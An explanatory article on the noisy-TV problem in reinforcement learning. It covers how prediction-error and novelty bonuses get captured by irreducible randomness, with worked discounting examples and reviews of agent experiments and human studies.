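# The noisy-TV problem: exploration bonuses captured by irreducible randomness

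## Background: exploration bonuses and the television thought experiment

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers often add a second reward, an *exploration bonus*, for encountering things the program cannot yet predict or has not seen before. A source of pure chance, such as a television showing static, can keep triggering this bonus indefinitely, and the program may stay in front of it and neglect its task. Researchers have known about the problem since 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes robust exploration near such sources as an open problem.

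### How a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop between an *agent*, the program that learns, and its *environment*, everything the program acts on. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the current image on a game screen, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent chooses each action using a *policy*, a rule based on what it has observed, and it learns by changing the policy to collect more reward. An observation may show only part of the environment's *state*, which is its full situation. In a maze, for example, the agent sees the corridor ahead but not the other rooms.

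Reward that arrives late counts for less. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected *discounted return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now; at 17 steps it is worth 0.84, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters.

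### Why designers add a bonus

All of this assumes that the agent finds some reward. In many tasks the reward is zero for almost every state and action, which Murphy and others call sparse reward, and an agent that has never received a reward has no reason to prefer one policy to another. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) compares this agent to a shopper looking for a particular cheese in a huge, maze-like supermarket, with no sign of whether they are getting closer.

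The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent pressing buttons at random will therefore almost never make the right sequence of moves. DQN, the DeepMind program that first learned a wide range of Atari games with a deep neural network, scored 0% of the human average on the game, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*.

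A simulated maze shows the same thing with fewer complications. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built one with nine rooms and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents also given an exploration bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

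One could instead write a denser task reward by hand, with small payments for apparent progress. This takes skill and it easily misfires: Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that gets a reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over without trying to win. An exploration bonus asks for no such knowledge of the task. The designer simply adds it on:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} + \beta \times \text{bonus}$$

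The weight $\beta$ sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. The literature calls the task reward extrinsic and the exploration bonus intrinsic. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function that doesn't depend on the agent's past experience. The bonus does depend on it, so the same room can yield a large bonus on the first visit and almost none on the thousandth. The scheme relies on this decline to move the agent on to other places.

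Most bonuses that pay for knowledge of the environment belong to one of three families:

- **Prediction error.** The agent trains a model to forecast its next observation, and the bonus is the size of the model's mistake.
- **Novelty.** The bonus is high in states that the agent has rarely visited. A common choice is $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, so that the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1.
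- **Learning.** The bonus measures how much the agent's model or beliefs improve as a result of what it observes.

There are also bonuses for mastering skills, which Aubret and colleagues treat as a class of their own.

The television thought experiment is mainly about prediction error, and it matters because prediction error is often a good guide to exploration. Burda and colleagues removed the task reward and trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments. One version of the agent scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent in Super Mario Bros. reached eleven different levels. Burda and colleagues suspect that this is partly because game designers place new sights along the path to success. In Breakout, losing resets the wall of bricks to a pattern the agent has seen many times, so the agent has to stay alive to keep seeing things it can't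 predict. In a few games, the same agents did worse than random play.

### A television in the maze

The bonus works, then, as long as whatever is hard to predict is also new. The thought experiment describes something that stays hard to predict after it is no longer new. In Savinov and Lillicrap's version, an agent is in a maze that contains a highly rewarding item and a television, and the agent has the remote control. The television has a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and every press of the remote switches to a channel at random.

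An agent with a prediction-error bonus gets some reward from the corridors at first, until its model can predict what lies around each corner, but the television keeps producing reward. After enough presses, the agent has seen every show and its model may have learned exactly what each one looks like, but the model still cannot predict which will come next. If there are ten equally likely channels, the best possible guess is wrong nine times in ten, no matter how many presses came before. So the agent stays at the television. Savinov and Lillicrap liken this to procrastination, and OpenAI likens it to a gambler at a slot machine.

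An agent may get more total discounted reward from pressing the remote than from reaching the rewarding item, even though the total includes the item's reward. Suppose the item gives a reward of 1, is 15 steps away and ends the run, while each press of the remote gives a weighted bonus of 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the item has a discounted value of 0.86, while pressing the remote forever has a value of $0.02/(1 - 0.99) = 2$. Even an agent that knew the way to the item would therefore get more total reward by continuing to press.

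Some differences between versions of the thought experiment matter. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button. The screen can also show static, which is a new image at every step, or shuffle a few fixed pictures. A model that forecasts the next image can't predict either, but a bonus that depends on whether the agent has seen an image before will be very different in the two cases.

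### From 1991 to the name

The idea is much older than the television thought experiment. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller, the part of the agent that acts, whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. As the model learned about one part of the environment, its errors and the resulting reward should fall, and the controller should become "bored" and move on to something it could not yet predict. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out a flaw: if the environment is partly random, the controller will focus on "parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable". It keeps receiving reward for the model's errors there, even though the model can't be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead.

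Schmidhuber (2007) later introduced the screen. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, which a reward for unpredictability favours even though the data are of no interest. The paper compares this agent with one that always stays in the dark, where observations are just as uninteresting but are favoured by a reward for predictability because they are perfectly predictable.

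The name "noisy-TV problem" dates from 2018, when Burda and colleagues introduced it in their large-scale study as the name of a "common thought experiment". The thought experiment was evidently already in circulation, but they took it literally and put a television in their maze. Some authors, including Murphy, also use the term "stochastic trap".

Better training methods have not removed the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that the raw prediction-error reward fails completely in a simulated world where some cells give random observations, because the error in those cells stays high however long the agent trains. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove a related result in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* Their environment is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between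 two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Play keeps the display on, and each press makes it show random digits and colours, according to a rule the agent already knows.

An agent can therefore learn nothing from the display. Yet for the prediction-error rewards studied, every optimal policy skips the inspection at any discount factor below 1. The same holds for a count-based novelty reward over any run of at least 64 steps. These policies are optimal for the stated rewards, so an agent that ends up at the display has not been badly trained, and a stronger learning algorithm would only get it there more reliably.

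### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two imaginary machines illustrate the distinction. The first has ten buttons, each permanently wired to either a red or a green lamp, but the agent does not know which. The second has one button, which tosses a fair coin and lights the red lamp for heads or the green lamp for tails.

Before it has pressed any buttons, the agent can expect half its guesses to be wrong on either machine. Once it has tried each of the ten buttons, it makes no more mistakes on the first machine, but on the second it is still wrong about half the time even after a thousand presses. The uncertainty about the wiring is *reducible*, or epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can remove. The uncertainty about the coin is *irreducible*, or aleatoric, because it comes from chance in the process itself, which no amount of data removes.

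Most things an agent meets are a mixture. A third machine might light the red lamp on 90% of presses, at random, with the agent ignorant of that figure. The agent can learn the figure, and its guesses get better as it does, but it will then guess red every time and be wrong one time in ten for ever. Hou and colleagues write this as a sum,

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon$$

in which the next observation $o'$ has one part, $g$, that the new state $s'$ and the action $a$ fix completely, and another part, $\epsilon$, that is noise. Experience can teach the agent $g$. As the noise grows, it accounts for more and more of what the agent observes, and hence for more of any bonus that rests on prediction error.

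The trouble is that a single mistake carries no label. A wrong guess on the first press looks the same on all three machines, and only the later record of errors tells them apart. With ten buttons such a record is cheap to collect. With camera images it is not, because the agent sees most states once at most. Hou and colleagues accordingly find that methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty tend to need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data, and that until the data have come in, noise dominates the exploration. (Where exactly the line between the two kinds runs is itself a matter of dispute.)

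### Four sources of prediction error

Chance is also not the only thing that can keep a forecast wrong. In their paper on random network distillation, a bonus that they designed with this problem in mind, Burda and colleagues name four sources of prediction error:

1. **Too little data.** The model has seen few examples like the present one. This is reducible uncertainty.
2. **Chance.** The outcome is random even given everything the model receives as input. This is irreducible uncertainty, and the television and the coin belong here.
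3. **Misspecification.** The model lacks information that it would need, or it is too simple to represent the true process. A television that ran through its channels in a fixed but very long order would defeat a model that sees only the current picture.
4. **Failed optimisation.** A good predictor exists among those the model could become, but training does not find it.

The designer wants to reward only the first. It is high where the agent has little experience and falls as experience accumulates, which is why prediction error can serve as a bonus. However, the agent receives a single number that combines all four.

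Because of the third and fourth sources, the noisy-TV problem can arise even in a world without randomness. Burda and colleagues note in the large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a model or a partial view of the environment can lead to exactly the same problem. Savinov and Lillicrap saw this happen in a simulated maze where the agent carried a laser-like gadget that left marks on the walls. The gadget was useless for the task of finding a rewarding item, but an agent with a prediction-error bonus spent its time tagging walls because its model could not predict what each mark would look like, though in theory the marks were predictable.

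The paper on random network distillation attributes the noisy-TV problem to chance alone, whereas OpenAI's summary of the same work attributes it to both chance and misspecification. The broader definition fits the wall-tagging agent better, because the agent can't distinguish a process that nobody could predict from one that its own model will never learn to predict, and it gets an equally steady bonus from both.

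## Why a reward for prediction error never runs out in front of noise

The reward for prediction error has two parts, one that learning removes and one that remains because it comes from randomness. An agent near a source of noise keeps receiving the second part for as long as it stays there.

### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose the agent's model gives each possible next observation $o$ a probability $q(o)$. If $o$ occurs, its *surprisal* is $-\log_2 q(o)$ bits. An observation has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if the model gave it 1/8, and 0 bits if the model was certain of it.

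Now let $p(o)$ be the true probability of each outcome. Writing $1/q$ as $1/p$ times $p/q$ turns the average surprisal into a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}\left[-\log_2 q(o)\right] = \underbrace{\sum_o p(o) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(o)}}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_o p(o) \log_2 \frac{p(o)}{q(o)}}_{\text{divergence } D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The entropy is the average surprisal of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so it depends on the world, not the model. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Training reduces the divergence but cannot reduce the entropy.

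If each press of a television remote brings up one of eight equally likely channels, the entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. An agent that starts out believing that one channel comes up half the time, and the other seven equally often, has an average surprisal of 3.46 bits per press. As it learns the true frequencies, the 0.46 bits of divergence disappear and the 3 bits of entropy remain. Static has far higher entropy. A frame with just 200 pixels, each black or white at random, carries 200 bits. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, note that each frame of television snow has very high surprisal because so many patterns are equally likely, even though a viewer soon finds it boring.

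The divergence alone would make a good bonus, and Achiam and Sastry (2017) set out to reward it in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They could not compute it because the formula contains the true probabilities, which the agent does not know. One of their two substitutes was plain surprisal, a reasonable approximation while the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth, as is usual early in training in a nearly deterministic world. Once the model is right, only the entropy is left, and the agent has an incentive to seek out the noisiest transitions.

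### The same split for squared error

Many agents forecast a single image or list of numbers instead of probabilities, and receive the squared distance between forecast and observation as their bonus. Burda and colleagues point out that this is surprisal too, for a model that assumes a bell curve of fixed width around its forecast. If $\hat{o}$ is the forecast and $\mu$ the true average of the outcomes, then for each number

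$$\mathbb{E}\left[(o - \hat{o})^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(o) + (\mu - \hat{o})^2.$$

The model can at best forecast the average, so the variance of the outcome remains as prediction error. For black-and-white static, the ideal forecast is a uniform grey, which is wrong about every pixel.

*Curiosity-Critic* measures this in a grid world of 900 cells. Half of the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The best forecast for a random cell is 1/2 for each pixel, which leaves an error of length $\sqrt{200 \times 1/4} \approx 7.07$. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. At the end, its model's average error on the learnable cells was 7.11, about the same as predicting 1/2 for every pixel. The average error for an agent that moved at random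 was 2.35.

Surprisal and squared error rank sources of noise differently. A one-pixel television that flips between black (0) and white (1) has 1 bit of entropy and a variance of 0.25. One that picks among eight nearly identical greys, spaced evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, has 3 bits of entropy and a variance of about 0.001. The first gives a reward more than 200 times larger under squared error, but the second gives the larger reward under surprisal. Which television captures an agent depends on the error measure, but some error remains under either. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) states that, for any chosen loss, the expected error is a reducible part plus the error that the best possible predictor would still make.

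### Three bits for ever

Suppose the agent with the eight-channel television can also visit a room it can learn. The room yields 4 bits on the first visit, and the amount halves with each later visit, so the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 bits. Reaching a goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.99 and the weight on the bonus is $\beta = 0.01$.

On the first visit the room beats the television, by 4 bits to 3. On the second it would yield only 2, so an agent that can choose freely between them at each step goes to the television and does not come back. It leaves half of what the room could have taught it unlearned. The television is worth

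$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.99} = 300 \text{ bits},$$

which the weight turns into 3 units of reward. That is three times the value of the goal, even if the goal is right next to the agent.

Changing the discount factor does not help. Raising it to 0.999 increases the television's value tenfold, to 3,000 bits. Lowering it reduces the television's value, but also the value of distant rewards. If the goal is 15 steps away, the television is worth more than the goal at every discount factor below 1. A high discount factor also helps exploration. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the random-network bonus, those with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99.

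### What capture requires

The example relies on four premises:

1. The noise persists.
2. The agent can stay with the noise or switch it on.
3. The bonus is large compared with the task reward.
4. Nothing else pays more.

Noise that doesn't last delays the agent instead of capturing it permanently. If the television breaks after 100 presses, the agent gains 1.9 units of reward from those presses and loses about 0.6 by reaching the goal 100 steps later, so it presses 100 times and then walks to the goal. A looped recording of static isn't lasting noise either if the model has enough memory to learn it.

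Noise that the agent cannot influence does much less harm. A flash of lightning yields a bonus, but the agent has no way to get more of it. If every place is equally noisy, the noise adds the same amount to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. Achiam and Sastry use a version of this argument to drop the entropy from their calculation where it is constant. The harm comes mainly when the agent's choices change how much noise it meets. Even uniform noise can change the ranking, however, if a run can end early. If every step anywhere yields 3 bits of noise, the agent in the example would lose 3 units of future bonus by reaching the goal, so it does better to wander forever.

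The television's bonus outweighs an adjacent goal whenever $\beta$ is above 1/300. At $\beta = 0.001$ the bonus is worth 0.3, and the agent prefers any goal less than about 120 steps away. However, lowering $\beta$ helps only an agent that already knows about the goal. Until then, the agent is comparing the television's 300 bits with the room's 8 at most, and $\beta$ multiplies both.

Achiam and Sastry defend surprisal by arguing that the bonus is most useful long before the model is accurate, and that the agent should not seek noise if it finds the task reward before entropy is all that remains of the bonus. This holds only if the task reward is also larger than the bonus, which it isn't in the eight-channel example. Their own settings were safer because they held the average weighted bonus to at most 0.001 per step in most of their simulated control tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99,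 receiving that bonus forever adds up to a discounted total of only 0.1.

Other common practices have the opposite effect. For random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary, which keeps it on a consistent scale across games and over time and makes its weight easier to choose. With a prediction-error bonus, the same rescaling would tend to magnify the errors that remained after the learnable ones had shrunk, and near a television those remaining errors come from noise.

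The last premise fails if the task gives enough reward. A task that yields a reward of 1 every 20 steps is worth about 4.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent does the task and ignores the television. If the goal is 15 steps away, gives its reward only once and does not end the run, the agent collects the reward and then returns to the remote control. A steady supply of new rooms at 4 bits each would also keep the agent moving, but a finite world eventually runs out of them. If the more rewarding alternative is a television with sixteen channels, at 4 bits a press, the agent switches to that television and continues to be rewarded for noise.

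In the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues analyse, a little extra noise is enough to draw the agent away from learning about the alarm. At startup, the agent can expect 2 bits of surprisal whether it inspects or plays. If it inspects, one bit reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and the other is a random colour; if it plays, both are noise. But the active display then yields 1 more bit at every second step, while a display that is off yields none, so every optimal policy skips the inspection. Orseau and others had observed the same attraction to noise in 2013, for idealised Bayesian agents.

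These premises concern what the agent would gain if it chose perfectly. Agents in training don't always do so, and in the maze where Burda and colleagues put a television, some eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

### Better predictors and weaker ones

When the noise is truly random, a more accurate model makes the problem worse, because the bonus for everything learnable shrinks sooner while the bonus for the noise remains. Suppose a better model learns the room faster, so that the bonus there falls to a quarter of its previous value on each visit instead of a half. The room now yields a total of 5.3 bits instead of 8, while the television still yields 3 bits per press.

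A better model can help when the unpredictability comes from the model's own limits. Imagine a second television with eight channels, where each press moves three channels ahead, wrapping around from the eighth to the first. The sequence isn't random, but suppose the agent's model can learn only how often each channel appears and can't take account of which one is showing now. Its best forecast is then 1/8 for every channel, and its surprisal stays at 3 bits per press forever.

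| Television | Entropy | Divergence after training | Bonus per press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random channel | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Three channels ahead, model ignores the current one | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

A model that took the current channel into account would bring the second row down to zero and leave the first as it is.

Partial observation has a similar effect. If a dial in the next room determines the next channel, someone who can see the dial can predict it perfectly, while an agent that sees only the screen has at best a 1/8 chance of being right. The relevant entropy is conditional on the model's input, so the same television can be random for one agent and predictable for another.

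*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty by splitting squared error into noise, bias and variance. The noise is the spread of the outcomes themselves. The bias is how far off the model would be on average across possible sets of training data, for example because it is too simple. The variance, which differs from the variance of the outcome discussed above, is how much the forecast would change if the model had trained on different experience. An exploring agent should seek out only this variance in its forecasts, but it observes the total error.

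### The opposite failure: a dark room

Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that the agent is rewarded for *low* surprisal, causes the opposite failure. The agent then does best in a familiar place where nothing happens, because entropy and divergence are both close to zero there. Schmidhuber's agent that stays in the dark is an example.

The free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, holds that organisms act to keep their surprisal low and revise their models to predict better. Critics objected that animals do not look for a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this "dark-room problem" in the form of a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

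The usual answer is that surprise is relative to a model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, agents have innate and learned prior beliefs, and most agents would find it highly surprising to be shut in a dark room. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives much the same reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had restated the objection. The answer seems sound for an animal that "expects" to be fed and warm. But it puts into the prior beliefs what a designer would otherwise put into a task reward, so an artificial agent without such beliefs has no reason to leave the room.

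*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it, neither of which received a task reward. It measures surprise against the states the agent has visited so far in the same run, not against a forecast of the next observation. In a static maze, the minimiser stood still, while the maximiser found its way to the goal. In a second world, the task was to catch butterflies that moved at random. The minimiser succeeded because each catch made the scene less varied, while the maximiser avoided catching any.

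Neither sign works everywhere, so Hugessen and colleagues let a third agent choose between them before each run. It favours whichever sign moves the entropy of its experience further, up or down, from that of an agent acting at random. In the maze, this agent reached the goal as consistently as the maximiser. But the rule measures how much the agent can change entropy, not how much it learns. An agent with a remote control can raise the entropy of what it sees by pressing more often than a random agent would, so a television could presumably capture this agent too.

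## Experiments with machines and people near a source of noise

Only experiments can show whether agents in training, or people, actually get stuck near a source of noise.

### A television in a simulated maze

The best-known test comes from the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues. They added a television to the nine-room maze, where agents with a prediction-error bonus had usually reached the goal, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

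They tested two versions of the agent, which forecast features of the image instead of the raw image. One forecast the output of a neural network with fixed random weights, given the image as input. The other forecast features that a network had learned by inferring the agent's action from the images before and after it. These learned features should leave out anything the agent cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, but they don't protect against this television because the agent itself changes the channel.

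The television drastically slowed learning for both versions. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps these agents had reached the goal by chance often enough to learn that it was worth more than the television, which is possible if the bonus is small compared with the task reward.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The study's curves generally average three runs, so "some agents" may be one or two. The study also compared how well the agents reached the goal, not how long they spent in front of the screen. Adding an action that is useless for the task might slow learning a little even if the action had no effect, so the slowdown is only indirect evidence of capture.

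Burda and colleagues added the television because they had not seen the problem in any of their games. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, adding the bonus to the task reward improved the score in four.

### Back and forth between two rooms

The problem did turn up in a game later the same year. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find, including Montezuma's Revenge. They used "sticky actions", which meant that at each step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use this setting to stop agents from memorising a sequence of button presses.

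One agent had no exploration bonus. A second had a bonus for errors in forecasting the next observation from the current observation and action. The third used random network distillation, which also pays for prediction error, but the agent predicts a fixed function of an observation that it already has, so chance in the game does not affect the right answer. The second and third agents were otherwise the same. Their average scores at the end of training were:

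| Game | No bonus | Bonus for errors about the next observation | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the second bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, because that depended on whether the game repeated an action. The boundary worked like a television with two channels that the agent could return to repeatedly.

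The squared error helps to explain why the agent settled on a boundary, even though sticky actions make every part of the game slightly unpredictable. Suppose the agent crosses with probability $p$, and the features of the two possible next images are a distance $d$ apart. Even the best forecast then has an expected squared error of

$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

If $p$ is 1/4, this is about $0.19\,d^2$. Whether an action repeats has an entropy of 0.81 bits both at the boundary and in the middle of a room. At the boundary, a repeat changes the whole picture, so $d$ is large, but in the middle of a room it may only shift the character by a few pixels, so $d$ is small.

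The agent scored 400 points here with the bonus and 2,497 without it. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!, although no agent found any positive reward in Pitfall!, so its scores can't be used to judge the bonus's effect. Venture had the same random repeats, but there the same bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712. The bonus can evidently still be useful when there is randomness that an agent can exploit.

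It is harder to tell how much of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge was due to noise, because Burda and colleagues used sticky actions in all their experiments and so had no run without them for comparison. Predicting the next observation may also be harder than the prediction task in random network distillation for reasons other than randomness. The strongest evidence that noise captured the exploration bonus is therefore the agent's behavior at the end of training, which closely fits that explanation.

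The game is no longer as hard for machines as it was. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, random network distillation averaged 10,070 points, and one run of a smaller version visited all 24 rooms of the first level. In 2019 Go-Explore, a program by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues that remembers promising places and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points. It explored a deterministic version of the game and learned to cope with randomness afterwards, which is a good way to beat the game but avoids the noisy-TV problem instead of solving it.

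### Planted noise and accidental noise

Most of the experimental evidence comes from noise that researchers added to see whether it would attract the agent, such as the television in the maze and the random cells in the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*. These tests show that capture can happen, but they reveal little about how often it would happen in an environment that wasn't designed to cause it.

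The two-room case is better evidence on that question, because nobody designed the room boundary to act as a noisy TV. Even so, the randomness wasn't part of the original game. Researchers had added it for another purpose, and the agent used it in a way they had not planned. Similarly, a robot with an unreliable motor might learn to stand wherever a motor slip would change its camera view the most.

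Two other accidents resemble the noisy-TV problem but are not quite examples of it. Savinov and Lillicrap's wall-tagging agent got stuck because of the limits of its model, not because of chance. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also had a curious agent play both sides of the Atari game Pong. The rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator, which began to cycle randomly through background colours. The agent's play triggered this noise, but there is no sign that the agent was seeking it, and once the colours started, the game no longer responded to its actions.

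The large-scale study, however, tested dozens of games and did not find the problem. This suggests that capture by randomness is uncommon in video games as people usually play them. But Atari games are a mild test because they are deterministic unless researchers add randomness, for example through sticky actions. An agent that watched a street through a camera or read web pages would encounter far more that it could not predict.

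### People who study a random subject

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) examined whether people get stuck as well in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They gave 382 people an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right.

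In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the game drew the answer at random every time, so players could expect to be wrong about half the time however long they practised. Each player had 15 compulsory turns with every family, then 250 turns in which they could choose freely.

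Ten and colleagues asked 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. These players spent 36.9% of their 250 free turns on the random family. The other 186 players, who had no such goal, spent 23.4% of their turns on the random family, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance, and preferred the easiest family. The difference between the groups lasted throughout the session.

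The goal of learning therefore led people to spend more time on the one family they couldn't learn. They need not have found randomness attractive in itself, because the instructions mentioned all four families, and a conscientious student who expects a test will naturally spend time on their worst subject. Still, a bonus for prediction error would produce the same pattern.

To find out what the players were following, Ten and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of each family is

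$$U = w_{PC} \times \text{percent correct} + w_{LP} \times \text{learning progress}.$$

Percent correct is calculated over the player's last 15 turns with that family, and learning progress is the change in that percentage between the earlier and later parts of those turns. A player with a negative $w_{PC}$ seeks out families they often get wrong, which is close to a reward for prediction error. A player with a positive $w_{LP}$ goes where their guesses are improving, as Schmidhuber proposed for machines in 1991.

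The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone. It was the best model for 71% of the players who had been told to learn and 74% of the others. People therefore seem to use both signals, though in different proportions.

Ten and colleagues compared players who mainly sought errors with players who mainly followed progress. After about 80 turns, the error-seekers increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one, while the progress-followers did not. By the end, 64% of the progress-followers had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error-seekers.

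Some of this is built into the method, because Ten and colleagues sorted the players by the same choices they then compared. The difference in mastery is more informative, but the players weren't randomly assigned to a style of curiosity, and the progress-followers may have differed in other ways. Progress is also hard to measure over so few turns. If the answers are random, the success rates in two halves of seven and eight turns will typically differ by about 26 percentage points by chance, so even a progress-follower will sometimes seem to be getting better at guessing them.

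### People who can change the channel

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people more directly in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They built an environment that people explored by clicking, and one part of it imitated a noisy television.

Each place in the environment was an on-screen image with three discs below it, and clicking on a disc led to another image. Six of the images formed a path to a goal. At each of these, one disc led a step forward and another led to one of two trap images, from which the player had to return to the start of the path. At the fourth image, the third disc led to a random one of 50 further images, which served as the noisy TV. From each of those, two discs led to another of the 50 at random and the third led back to the path.

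The players had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where they were. In practice everyone reached the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was around one in a hundred million. Modirshanechi and colleagues randomly chose how much this goal was worth to each player. Players who found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, unlike those who found the 4-franc goal.

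The analysis covered 57 people. During the first search, they learned to avoid the traps, but they spent more of their time among the random images in the second half than in the first. In the four later searches, the 2-franc group took the longest to return to the goal and spent the most time among the random images. Their search time did not appear to fall from one search to the next, although the evidence that it stayed constant is modest (a Bayes factor of 3.7, from 21 people). Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back to the random images, although they could not gain any money by doing so.

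When Modirshanechi and colleagues asked the players to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal. Each link on that path appeared in at least three-quarters of the maps, so the players were not simply lost.

For the 2-franc group, searching made sense at first because better goals existed, but continuing to search in the same place was harder to justify. An ideal learner would have worked out how the random images were connected and gradually lost interest in them. Players also lost only time by wandering, and Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that a penalty for time spent or for each action could change the behaviour.

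Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later searches. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. The four may well have been inattentive, but a person completely captured by the random images would have produced the same data, so the exclusion may have hidden the most extreme cases.

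### Novelty, surprise or learning

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared three possible explanations for this behaviour, each in the form of an exploration bonus:

- **Surprise** is the surprisal of the next image, given the current image and the player's click.
- **Information gain** is how much the player's estimate of the connections changes after seeing where a click leads.
- **Novelty** is $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the share of all visits so far that went to image $s$.

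A surprise bonus stays at about $\log_2 50 = 5.6$ bits for each random click, while information gain runs out as the player learns the connections. Novelty, as measured here, does not run out even after the player has seen every image, because it depends on an image's share of the visits. Suppose a player spends half their time among the 50 random images and half among the other eight. Each random image then receives 1/100 of the visits and earns 6.6 bits, while each of the others receives 1/16 and earns 4 bits. These numbers stay the same however long the player continues, whereas a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ would shrink towards zero everywhere.

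The novelty model fitted best by a wide margin, overall and within each of the three groups. Information gain came second. The novelty model also best reproduced 43 statistics of the players' behaviour, such as the share of time they spent among the random images. It predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the last, compared with the 33% that guessing would get right.

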